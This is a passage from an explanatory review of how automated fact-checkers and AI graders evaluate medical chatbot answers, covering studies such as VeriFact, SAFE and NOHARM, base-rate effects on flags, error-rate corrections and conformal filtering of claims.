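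A checker that compares a text with one patient's records has a smaller collection to search, but can still miss important notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built such a checker for summaries of hospital stays. It splits the patient's notes into short facts, retrieves those most relevant to each claim, and has the open model Llama 3.1 70B decide whether the notes support the claim, don't support it or don't address it. For AI-written summaries, the number of retrieved facts made a large difference:

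| Facts retrieved per claim | Agreement with clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 77.3% |
| 25 | 85.3% |
| 50 | 88.8% |

Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the team's hardware allowed.

A checker's verdict can depend on the order of the facts it is given. One claim was that a patient had become confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The notes recorded the mix-up but not that it caused the confusion, which doctors had attributed to an infection. Llama rejected the claim when the facts were listed by relevance but accepted it when the same facts were listed chronologically.

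### High agreement when most claims are true

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority verdict became the reference label. If all three disagreed, the statement was reviewed further. VeriFact agreed with the consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time, so the researchers concluded that VeriFact probably outperforms the average clinician.

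The first figure is for whole sentences, however, and the second is for atomic claims. These are the like-for-like figures for the AI-written summaries:

| Unit | VeriFact and the consensus | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

VeriFact still scores higher than clinicians on sentences, but the comparison with a consensus favours it, as it favoured GPT-4 in the SourceCheckup test. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives VeriFact's figure as 93.2% in the later version of the study, published in NEJM AI, again compared with 88.5% for clinicians.

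The agreement figures imply that all three clinicians marked roughly 80% of the atomic claims in the AI-written summaries as supported. A program that accepted every claim would therefore match the consensus at least that often without catching any errors. Llama also wrote the summaries it was checking, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes.

Clinicians disagreed most about the claims that might be wrong, so the reference labels are least certain where they matter most for catching errors. When at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%, about what a two-against-one split gives.

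VeriFact did much worse on the summaries that the patients' own doctors wrote. Its agreement on atomic claims was 64.9%, rising to 79.2% when the researchers merged "not supported" and "not addressed". The doctors knew things that were missing from the available notes, so some claims that VeriFact couldn't support may well have been true.

High accuracy can also be misleading for claims from chatbot answers, because outright contradictions can be rare. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *MEDFACT*, which is unrelated to the Chinese texts above despite its name. They had a language model answer 1,321 medical questions in Chinese and split the answers into 7,409 claims. For each claim, another model condensed the top three Google results into a passage of evidence. Students with medical backgrounds then corrected a language model's draft verdicts.

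The evidence fully supported 66% of the claims, partly supported 21%, contradicted 1% and was irrelevant to 2%. It left the other 10% uncertain. The most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, gave the right verdict on 71% of the 1,159 test claims, compared with 64% for a program that always answered "supported". People got 89% right on a separate sample.

The results differ for contradicted claims alone. They made up 1.3% of the test, so a program that labelled every claim "refuted" would have an F1 of 0.03. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and people scored 0.84. The best model was Qwen3-32B, at 0.52. Both models clearly did better than the baseline, but the test had only about 15 contradicted claims, so a few different verdicts could change the scores considerably.

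Like GPT-Researcher, the models sometimes took evidence on the right subject as support for a claim. For example, one claim gave the normal range for AST, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests. The evidence explained what AST does but gave no range, so the correct verdict was "uncertain", but the models answered "partially supported".

Reasoning had mixed effects here too. Turning it on lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 58% to 42% but raised the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 55% to 63%.

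### The error rates side by side

*Towards Unified Factuality Evaluation for Biomedical QA and Summarization* (Roy and Roy, 2026) scored biomedical text from four open models claim by claim. Evidence contradicted 13.4% to 24.7% of the claims, and 23% to 41% lacked support. These percentages describe the models' answers, not how often the checker was wrong. The paper's combined factuality score correlated at 0.68 with how many claims could be verified, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

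A blank cell in the table below means the published F1, agreement or correlation figures aren't enough to calculate the error rate. The rates for MedHallu assume that half the answers were wrong.

| Study | Material | Share of false items | Verifier | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Chinese medical texts | 50% | Medical professionals | 26% | 22% |
| He and colleagues | Chinese medical texts | 50% | Doubao, thinking mode | 24% | 37% |
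| He and colleagues | Chinese medical texts | 50% | DeepSeek-R1 with debate | 4% | 84% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Answers to research questions | About 50% | GPT-4o alone | 25% | 29% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Answers to research questions | About 50% | GPT-4o with the right passage | 13% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claims from AI answers | 1.3% contradicted | GPT-4o with web evidence | | |
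| Chung and colleagues | AI-written hospital summaries | | Llama 3.1 70B with patient notes | | |
| Roy and Roy | Claims in biomedical text | 13–25% contradicted | | | |

Missed errors and false alarms are easier to compare between studies than F1, which rises with the share of false items. If the medical professionals kept the same error rates on a collection with 13.6% false items, their F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.47, and Doubao's from 0.71 to 0.37. GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.431 on MedSNIP's snippets lies between the two, so it is better than it first appears. The comparison is rough because the Chinese texts were deliberately difficult, while the snippets came from ordinary AI answers.

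The verifiers in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains the final VeriFact data, released in August 2026. It has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from more models, but these are also open models from the same period, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Newer models should miss fewer errors because they have more medical knowledge. Experts who examined DeepSeek-R1's mistakes for He and colleagues attributed 76% of them to insufficient medical knowledge. False alarms may decline more slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models that He and colleagues tested, but it rejected more correct texts than any other.

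## How much should one trust a flag?

The chance that a flagged claim is false depends on the checker's error rates and on what share of the checked claims are false.

### One checker, three sets of claims

Take an invented checker that catches 80% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones, and give it 1,000 claims at a time:

| | 50% false | 10% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
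| True claims flagged | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Total flags | 450 | 170 | 114 |
| Flags that are right | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| Cleared claims that are false | 18% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

When 10% of the claims are false, a flagged claim is slightly more likely to be true than false. When 2% are false, six in seven flags are false alarms. The checker's error rates are the same in every column, but when fewer claims are false, there are more true claims for it to flag by mistake. A test in which half the items are false therefore makes flags look much more reliable than they would be on ordinary answers.

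Odds make the calculation quicker. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the share of false claims caught divided by the share of true claims flagged, here 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. If 10% of claims are false, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a 47% chance that the flagged claim is false. In Pandit and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed 13% of errors and wrongly flagged 12% of true claims when given the right passage. At those rates, 45% of flags would be right if 10% of claims were false, and 13% if 2% were.

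Reducing false alarms helps most when errors are rare. In the 2% column, only 17% of a checker's flags would be correct even if it caught every false claim. If it instead halved its false alarms, 25% would be correct.

### From claims to answers

MedScore extracts about 12 claims per medical answer. If the invented checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a wholly correct answer with 12 claims has a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, chance of getting at least one flag. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a checker that wrongly flags no more than about 0.9% of true claims.

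A developer could reject an answer only if it collects several flags. These are the shares of 12-claim answers that each rule would reject, again with independent mistakes:

| Reject the answer if it has | All claims true | One false claim | Three false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 72% | 94% | Over 99% |
| At least two flags | 34% | 61% | 96% |
| At least three flags | 11% | 26% | 77% |

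Counting flags works for answers that are wrong in several places, but it lets through many answers with a single mistake, which could be in the dose. A minimum factuality score has the same weakness. An answer with one flag among 12 claims scores 92%, so a rule that rejects answers below 90% would reject it only if it had a second flag.

In practice, a checker's mistakes tend to cluster. If its library doesn't cover a drug, it may flag every claim about that drug. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims on half of all topics and 18% on the other half. The average is still 10%, but the share of correct answers with at least one flag falls from 72% to 56%. Clustering also makes errors easier to miss. If its mistakes were independent, the checker would catch at least one of three false claims 99% of the time. If all three claims follow from one misconception, which the checker may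 share, it may catch all or none of them, and the chance of catching at least one drops to 80%.

Some verifiers give each claim a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose an answer contains 12 claims, each with a 98% probability of being true. Scoring the answer by its least probable claim would give 98%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 78%, which is the probability that every claim is true if the claims are independent. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the product. Its program ranks the claims from most to least probable and keeps them while the running product stays above a threshold.

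### Correcting a measured error rate

A hospital may care less about single flags than about how often its chatbot is wrong overall. The flag rate is a poor estimate of this. In the invented example, the checker flagged 17% of claims when only 10% were false. If the hospital knows the checker's *sensitivity* (another name for its recall) and *specificity* (the share of true claims it clears), it can work backwards:

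true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. The paper also shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. For the invented checker, the flag rate is too high when fewer than a third of claims are false and too low when more are.

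The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and it becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. Even with a good checker, the estimate can be far off when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of claims are false and the hospital believes that specificity is 90%. The formula returns 4.8% if specificity is really 88%, and an impossible −0.8% if it is really 92%. A two-point mistake is easy to make, because an estimate of specificity from 100 true claims has a standard error of three points.

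The correction can also fail because a checker may be better at judging one chatbot than another. In an example from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

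Fiedler recommends reporting both figures for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models.

### What a small expert sample adds

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. An expert labels a random sample of the claims, the checker judges all of them, and the sample shows how far off the checker is on average:

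estimate = expert's false rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

In the basic method, λ is 1. Suppose the checker flags 17% of 50,000 claims. In a random sample of 200 of them, it flags 38 (19%) and the expert finds 24 false (12%). The estimate is 12% + (17% − 19%), or 10%. The method lowers the expert's figure because the sample contains a larger share of flagged claims than the full set. A refined version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

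Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the basic method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula. Their equations give these approximate 95% margins of error for the invented checker, with 10% of claims false, 200 expert labels and a very large number of unlabelled claims:

| Method | Margin of error |
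|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±6.2 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 points |

Two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the checker. With 200 expert labels, PPI++ is as precise as about 290 labels would be without the checker, a useful but modest gain. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven AI judges on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The formula was no more precise for any of the seven than using the same number of human labels directly, though the strongest judges came close.

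The sensitivity and specificity formula has an advantage over basic prediction-powered inference when the labelled claims don't come from the hospital's own chatbot. Suppose the hospital uses an old test set in which half the claims are false. The checker flags 45% of that set, five points below the true rate, so basic prediction-powered inference would add five points to the hospital's 17% and give 22%. The formula would still give 10%, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Labelling a fresh random sample of the chatbot's claims avoids both the wrong correction and the need for that assumption. Every method here treats the expert's labels as correct, so mistakes in them carry over into the estimate.

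### Removing claims until the rest are safe enough

These corrections improve an average but don't show which claims to keep. A developer could keep only the verdicts above a confidence threshold, as Iqbal and colleagues did, accepting lower coverage for higher accuracy. But a threshold of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that 90% of the remaining verdicts are right, because a model's confidence may not match how often it is correct.

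Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold from labelled answers instead. Their method, *conformal factuality*, removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meet a chosen error rate α:

1. Collect *n* answers, split them into claims and have people label each claim.
2. Score every claim. One good score is how many of five fresh answers to the same question repeat it.
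3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose the ibuprofen answer contains two false claims, one about the dose that scores 0.85 and one about a three-day recovery that scores 0.40, while its five true claims score 0.90 or more. A threshold just above 0.85 removes only the false claims. If the dose claim had scored 0.96, the threshold would have to be above 0.96 to remove it, and would also remove every true claim that scored lower. Filtering out a single high-scoring error can therefore remove much of an answer's correct content.

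With 99 labelled answers and α = 10%, the method takes the 90th threshold. A new answer needs some threshold of its own, which is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th and that the filter removes every false claim. In general:

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee covers the whole answer and doesn't require the claims to be independent. A stricter guarantee needs more labelled answers, at least 99 for an error rate of 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

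Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies written by GPT-4. The share with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning the new questions and answers must be like the labelled ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. Merging must also leave the meaning of the claims unchanged. The guarantee also uses the labels' definition of "true." *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts only supported claims as factual, so its 90% and 95% targets are for support from the evidence. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to check the facts extracted from drug labels and acknowledges that this may have biased the reference labels.

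### What remains of a medical answer

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied the method to GPT-3.5's answers to several thousand medical questions. At a 90% target, it kept an average of only 24% of the claims. Combining four measures of confidence into one score raised this to 39%.

One question asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. The answer gave the recommended age, the number of doses and the gap between them. Meeting the 90% target meant deleting almost all of it. Cherian and colleagues instead adjust the target so that about 70% of the claims are kept, and report the resulting probability that the answer has no errors. For the shingles answer, this probability was 63%, and nearly everything stayed. Across the dataset, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, so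 about 63% of the answers given a 63% probability had no errors. A patient would still face a 37% chance that the answer contained at least one error.

"No errors" was also weak evidence of accuracy here, because GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers.

A 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. If four-fifths of questions were common ones and the rest were about rare drugs, the guarantee would hold even if 95% of the common answers were free of errors but only 70% of the rare-drug answers were. Noh and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group, such as a type of medical question, and promise the same error rate in every group. They argue that adjustable targets are unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed guarantee. But each group needs its own labelled answers, and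 the guarantee still doesn't cover a particular patient.

If the filter removes every claim from an answer, the answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how many answers still contain anything and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter often left little of use. When the researchers applied a threshold set on GPT-4's claims to another model's claims, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems.

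In another test, replacing some true claims with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of error-free answers. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee, but many more answers came out empty. The scores couldn't reliably separate the plausible errors from the truth, so the only safe threshold removed most of both.

Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. If an answer says that ibuprofen relieves knee pain and that people on warfarin should avoid it, a filter might delete the warning because it has a lower score. The remaining sentence is true, but it could lead a reader on warfarin to take ibuprofen. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also be coherent, but a coherent answer can still lack a warning.

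A weaker guarantee allows more of an answer to be kept. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) limit the average share of remaining claims that are false, using the same medical data as Cherian and colleagues. This is hard to guarantee because deleting a true claim raises that share. If one of four claims is false, for example, deleting a true one raises the share from 25% to 33%. Their method met every target they tried and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. But if each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, 72% of 12-claim answers would contain at least one error. Prinster and colleagues note that average guarantees are less informative for individual decisions.

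### Weighting errors by harm

None of these methods distinguishes a wrong dose from a wrong date. The seven-claim ibuprofen answer would score 86% whether its only mistake were the dose or the three-day recovery.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on medical cases, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. If the dose had a weight of 24 and the other six claims had a weight of 1 each, the answer with the wrong dose would score 6 ÷ 30, or 20%, and the one with the wrong recovery time would score 29 ÷ 30, or 97%. NOHARM also counts harm from omissions. Experts rate how appropriate each possible action is on a scale from 1 to 9, and a model loses credit for leaving out an appropriate action as well as for recommending an inappropriate one.

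The weights are hard to justify. NOHARM's researchers chose theirs because those values kept the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. Clinicians can at least sort errors by severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they graded wrong treatment steps on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. The scale ranks harms but can't be used to work out how many mild ones equal a death.

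*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, weights claims by verdict, with 1 for refuted, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for supported, so a refuted date counts twice as much as an uncertain dose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores answers by how much risky language they contain, such as doses, treatment instructions and high-risk drugs, whether or not that language is correct. A correct warning about warfarin could raise that score, so the score is more useful for choosing which claims to check first than for finding errors.

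Weights also help to decide when a flag is worth a person's time. Suppose a pharmacist's check counts as a loss of 1, and missing a mild, moderate or severe error counts as a loss of 5, 40 or 120, in the same ratio as NOHARM's weights. A check is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is false, multiplied by the loss from missing the error, is more than 1. When 2% of claims are false, a flagged claim has a 14% chance of being false, so it is worth checking if the possible harm is moderate (0.14 × 40 = 5.6) but not if it is mild (0.14 × 5 = 0.7). When 10% are false, even a cleared claim has a 2.4% chance of being false. If the possible harm is severe (0.024 × 120 ≈ 2.9), the pharmacist should check the claim whether or not it was flagged.

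## Which errors do checkers catch that human raters miss?

To find out whether a checker catches errors that human raters miss, researchers have to give both the same claims and count how often each was right when they disagreed. Separate accuracy figures don't show this. If a rater and a checker each catch 80 of the 100 errors in a set of answers, the checker may have caught the same 80, which adds nothing, or its 80 may include all 20 that the rater missed.

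Few studies report how many errors checkers catch that human raters miss. In the audit by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, the first checker was right about 40 of the 56 hidden claims that the specialists got wrong (71%) and 64 of the 87 that they got right (74%). The checker was almost as accurate on the claims the specialists got wrong as on the others, so it could correct many of their mistakes.

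### SAFE and the crowd workers

The best-known comparison of this kind involves SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main test, carries out every step:

1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone.
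3. It sets aside facts that have no bearing on the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads three results. It can then write another query based on what it has found, up to five in all.
5. It reasons about the results and labels the fact supported or not supported.

For the ibuprofen dose, SAFE might first search for "maximum daily dose of ibuprofen". If the results gave both 1,200 mg and 2,400 mg, it could then search for the limit without a prescription. But SAFE reads only the search previews, so it would miss a limit that appears further down a page.

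Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on 16,011 facts from 496 biographies that Min and colleagues' freelancers had already checked against Wikipedia. SAFE gave the same label as the freelancers for 72% of the facts. Wei and colleagues picked 100 of the disagreements at random and looked up the facts themselves. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the freelancers in 19, and neither in the other 5. SAFE cost about $0.19 per biography, compared with $4 for the freelancers.

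If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE was right and the freelancers wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76), and the reverse was true of about 5%. Nobody rechecked the 72% on which they agreed, so neither side's overall accuracy is known. If all the labels they agreed on were correct, SAFE would be 93% accurate and the freelancers 77%. Any mistakes they shared would lower both figures.

The result also doesn't show that SAFE caught more false facts. Some of the disagreements settled in its favor may have been about true facts that the freelancers had rejected. The researchers who built SAFE settled the disagreements, and both they and SAFE could search the whole web, while the freelancers could use only Wikipedia. If a newspaper mentioned a footballer's first club and Wikipedia didn't, a freelancer who followed the instructions would have marked the fact as unsupported and been judged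 wrong.

The first version of the paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected that doing better than a poorly paid crowd worker doesn't make a program better than a professional fact-checker. A later version claims only that language models can outperform crowdsourced annotators, which is what the experiment tested. SAFE did much worse against specialists' labels in the DeepFact test, where it rejected most of the supported sentences.

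Even so, the comparison is relevant to chatbot training. The freelancers had a reference work open, so raters who look nothing up would probably miss more of the errors that a web search exposes.

### The laboratories' own graders

AI companies use similar programs to measure their own chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a language model with web access that grades ChatGPT's answers by extracting claims and marking major and minor errors. To test this grader, people independently judged claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. A "manual inspection" of the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

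The card doesn't state who carried out the inspection, how many disagreements they examined, whether they knew which verdict came from the grader, or what the people who judged the claims knew about the subjects. As with SAFE, the outcome depends on the people judging the claims, and even less is known about them here. The check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it couldn't reveal errors in sentences the grader had skipped.

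OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the card, gives the grader's results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These error rates make the 75% agreement between people and the grader harder to interpret. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so a program that accepted every claim would have agreed with it at least 87% of the time, more often than people did. Either the sample for the human check had a much higher share of errors than ordinary answers, or people flagged many claims that the grader accepted. The card gives no breakdown that would show which.

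The fast version of GPT-5 also made fewer claims than GPT-4o, about 6.5 per answer compared with 7.8, so some of the drop in answers with a major error may come from writing less. The reasoning model made nearly as many claims as GPT-4o and had far fewer errors, so brevity explains little of its improvement.

For open-ended questions, OpenAI used its o3 model as a second grader. o3 listed the claims in an answer, looked them up in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The questions came from FActScore and from LongFact, which Wei and colleagues had published with SAFE. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Because o3 also graded its own answers, it may have missed some of its own mistakes, which would make GPT-5's lead look smaller than it was. The card describes a human check only for the first grader.

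In their sections on factual errors, OpenAI's system cards from 2026 report new tests but no new human check of a grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because they made more claims. Suppose, for example, that an answer makes ten claims, each with a 5% chance of error, so that 40% of such answers contain at least one error. If the chance of error per claim falls by 23%, to 3.85%, an answer with 12 or 13 claims is almost as likely to contain an error as before, so a person who acts on the whole answer gains very little.

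OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) added a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access found significantly fewer errors in the model's answers than in its predecessor's, especially on these questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) returned to the flagged conversations and reported whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

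Testing for a repeat of a known error is a sensible addition, because the grader has a specific error to check for. But the collection includes only conversations in which a user noticed an error and flagged it, so it leaves out those in which a fluent mistake fooled the user. The grader may still find other errors that users missed in the flagged conversations. The medical, legal and financial questions are better suited to finding mistakes that people miss, but OpenAI published no evidence of how well its grader judges the answers.

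### Seven kinds of error

A single agreement rate also covers both errors that a checker can detect by looking up facts and errors that it can't detect. The table sorts these errors by type. Unless otherwise noted, the entries for raters apply to people who haven't been given the evidence.

| Error | Medical example | Do raters catch it? | Do checkers catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A made-up trial backs the 2,400 mg dose | Probably seldom, unless they look it up; direct comparisons are lacking | Usually, though gaps in databases cause false alarms |
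| Wrong number or dose | 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day without a prescription | Often not, unless they have the leaflet | Often, if the search finds the right leaflet |
| False standalone fact | Varicose veins cause "intermittent cardiac arrest" | Professionals caught about three-quarters in one test; lay raters probably catch fewer | The best-balanced models did about as well, with more false alarms |
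| False causal link | A drug gets the blame for a cough that began before the patient took it | Evidence is lacking | Often not, if splitting separates cause from effect; no reliable rate |
| Right in general, wrong for this patient | Ibuprofen for a sprained knee in someone on warfarin | Clinicians can, but they agree less about such cases; no reliable rate | Only if the verifier sees the question; too few test cases for a rate |
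| Omission | The answer never mentions warfarin | Specialists can, with a list of necessary actions; little evidence on ordinary raters | No, if the checker judges only stated claims |
| Misleading emphasis | A small benefit opens the answer and a serious risk comes last | Experts can judge balance; no error rate | No, if the checker judges claims one at a time; evidence on other methods is lacking |

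Checkers have the clearest advantage in the first three rows, where looking something up is often enough to expose the error. The advantage is probably largest over people who lack time or medical training, such as the raters in Wen et al. and the lay readers in Shekar et al.

*First, do NOHARM* includes a case in which advice that is reasonable in general was wrong for the patient. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her blood pressure became unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose more slowly, after drugs to prevent another reaction. Doctors often do this after a mild reaction, so a checker could find plenty of support for it, but the guidance after a reaction as severe as hers is to stop the drug. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

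### When the facts are right but the reasoning is wrong

An AI answer can draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced errors in 86% of the comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining errors they examined to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge.

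This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' result, in which experts blamed 76% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on insufficient medical knowledge, but the two studies involved different tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was checking texts that each contained at most one factual error, and knowing the fact was usually enough to catch it. The physicians in the other study were examining the errors in models' answers to more complicated questions. As models learn more facts, reasoning errors may make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain, and a checker that looks up facts one at a time is poorly suited to finding them.

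ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause a dry cough. In a test described in *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, an article on HealthManagement.org, several models attributed a patient's cough to the drug even though the dates in the question ruled it out. A reader could recognise this mistake without rare medical knowledge by checking whether the patient started the drug before the cough began.

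A checker might split such an answer into three claims: the patient has a dry cough, the patient takes an ACE inhibitor, and ACE inhibitors can cause a dry cough. All three are true, but the answer wrongly concludes that the drug caused this cough. The dates that disprove this conclusion are in the patient's timeline, not in a textbook. Keeping related clauses together, as Iqbal and colleagues do, would preserve the conclusion, but the verifier would still need that timeline. It would also have to avoid inferring the cause from the familiar association between the drug and the symptom, as the first model did.

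A medical model used as a verifier won't necessarily reason better about patients than a general model. In the hallucination study, general models gave error-free answers in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for medical models. Some of the medical models were smaller, so the gap doesn't show that medical training made them worse.

### What the answer leaves out

Omissions are a more serious problem for checkers, because an incomplete answer may contain no false sentence to find. In another part of the hallucination study, annotators with medical training reviewed models' answers about 20 hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models mostly put events in the right order but left some out, including one patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use. In a cancer case, a model left out a markedly raised lactate level, which can mean that the body's tissues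 are short of oxygen.

*First, do NOHARM* measures how much harm such gaps could cause. Its 100 core cases are based on written questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. An automatic grader compared each AI system's advice with the actions that three physicians had rated for that case. The whole test included 4,249 rated actions. An error counted as severe if the system left out or recommended an action and all three physicians had rated the potential harm of doing so as severe.

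The 2026 revision compares 20 language models and four medical search tools. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst system was safer. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and even a checker that caught every harmful recommendation would miss those omissions.

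That share probably doesn't apply to every medical answer. NOHARM requires a complete plan for a difficult case, while someone with a sprained knee may want two sentences. The grader also often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added anyway. The figures describe potential harm in selected cases, not injuries to real patients.

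The size of the problem also depends on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2's published scores average 0.7 across ten emergency ("golden hour") scenarios, but 1.8 across nine on harm reduction, which aims to make risky behaviour less dangerous. In one of those nine, it got the worst possible score. Many of the scores come from a single response, so the averages are rough, but a model that omits little on one subject may still omit more on another.

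NOHARM can detect omissions because specialists listed beforehand what each answer should contain. Its automatic grader matches answers to that list about as reliably as a doctor would, with a kappa of 0.80 against physicians, compared with 0.78 between physicians. A checker that receives a new question has no such list, so it can't detect omissions this way.

One alternative is to ask a language model what an answer leaves out. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives the instructions for a program called OmissionDetector, which reads a medical question and answer and lists any gaps, with a harm level and a confidence score for each. Its instructions are to find "the smallest omission" that could cause even very slight harm. Almost any answer short enough to be readable omits something like that, so the program is likely to raise many false alarms unless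 a developer filters its list by harm.

Another option is to have a second model revise the whole answer. In NOHARM's tests, reviewing another model's advice improved the severity-weighted score by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than when a model reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work, and a weak reviewer could make good advice worse.

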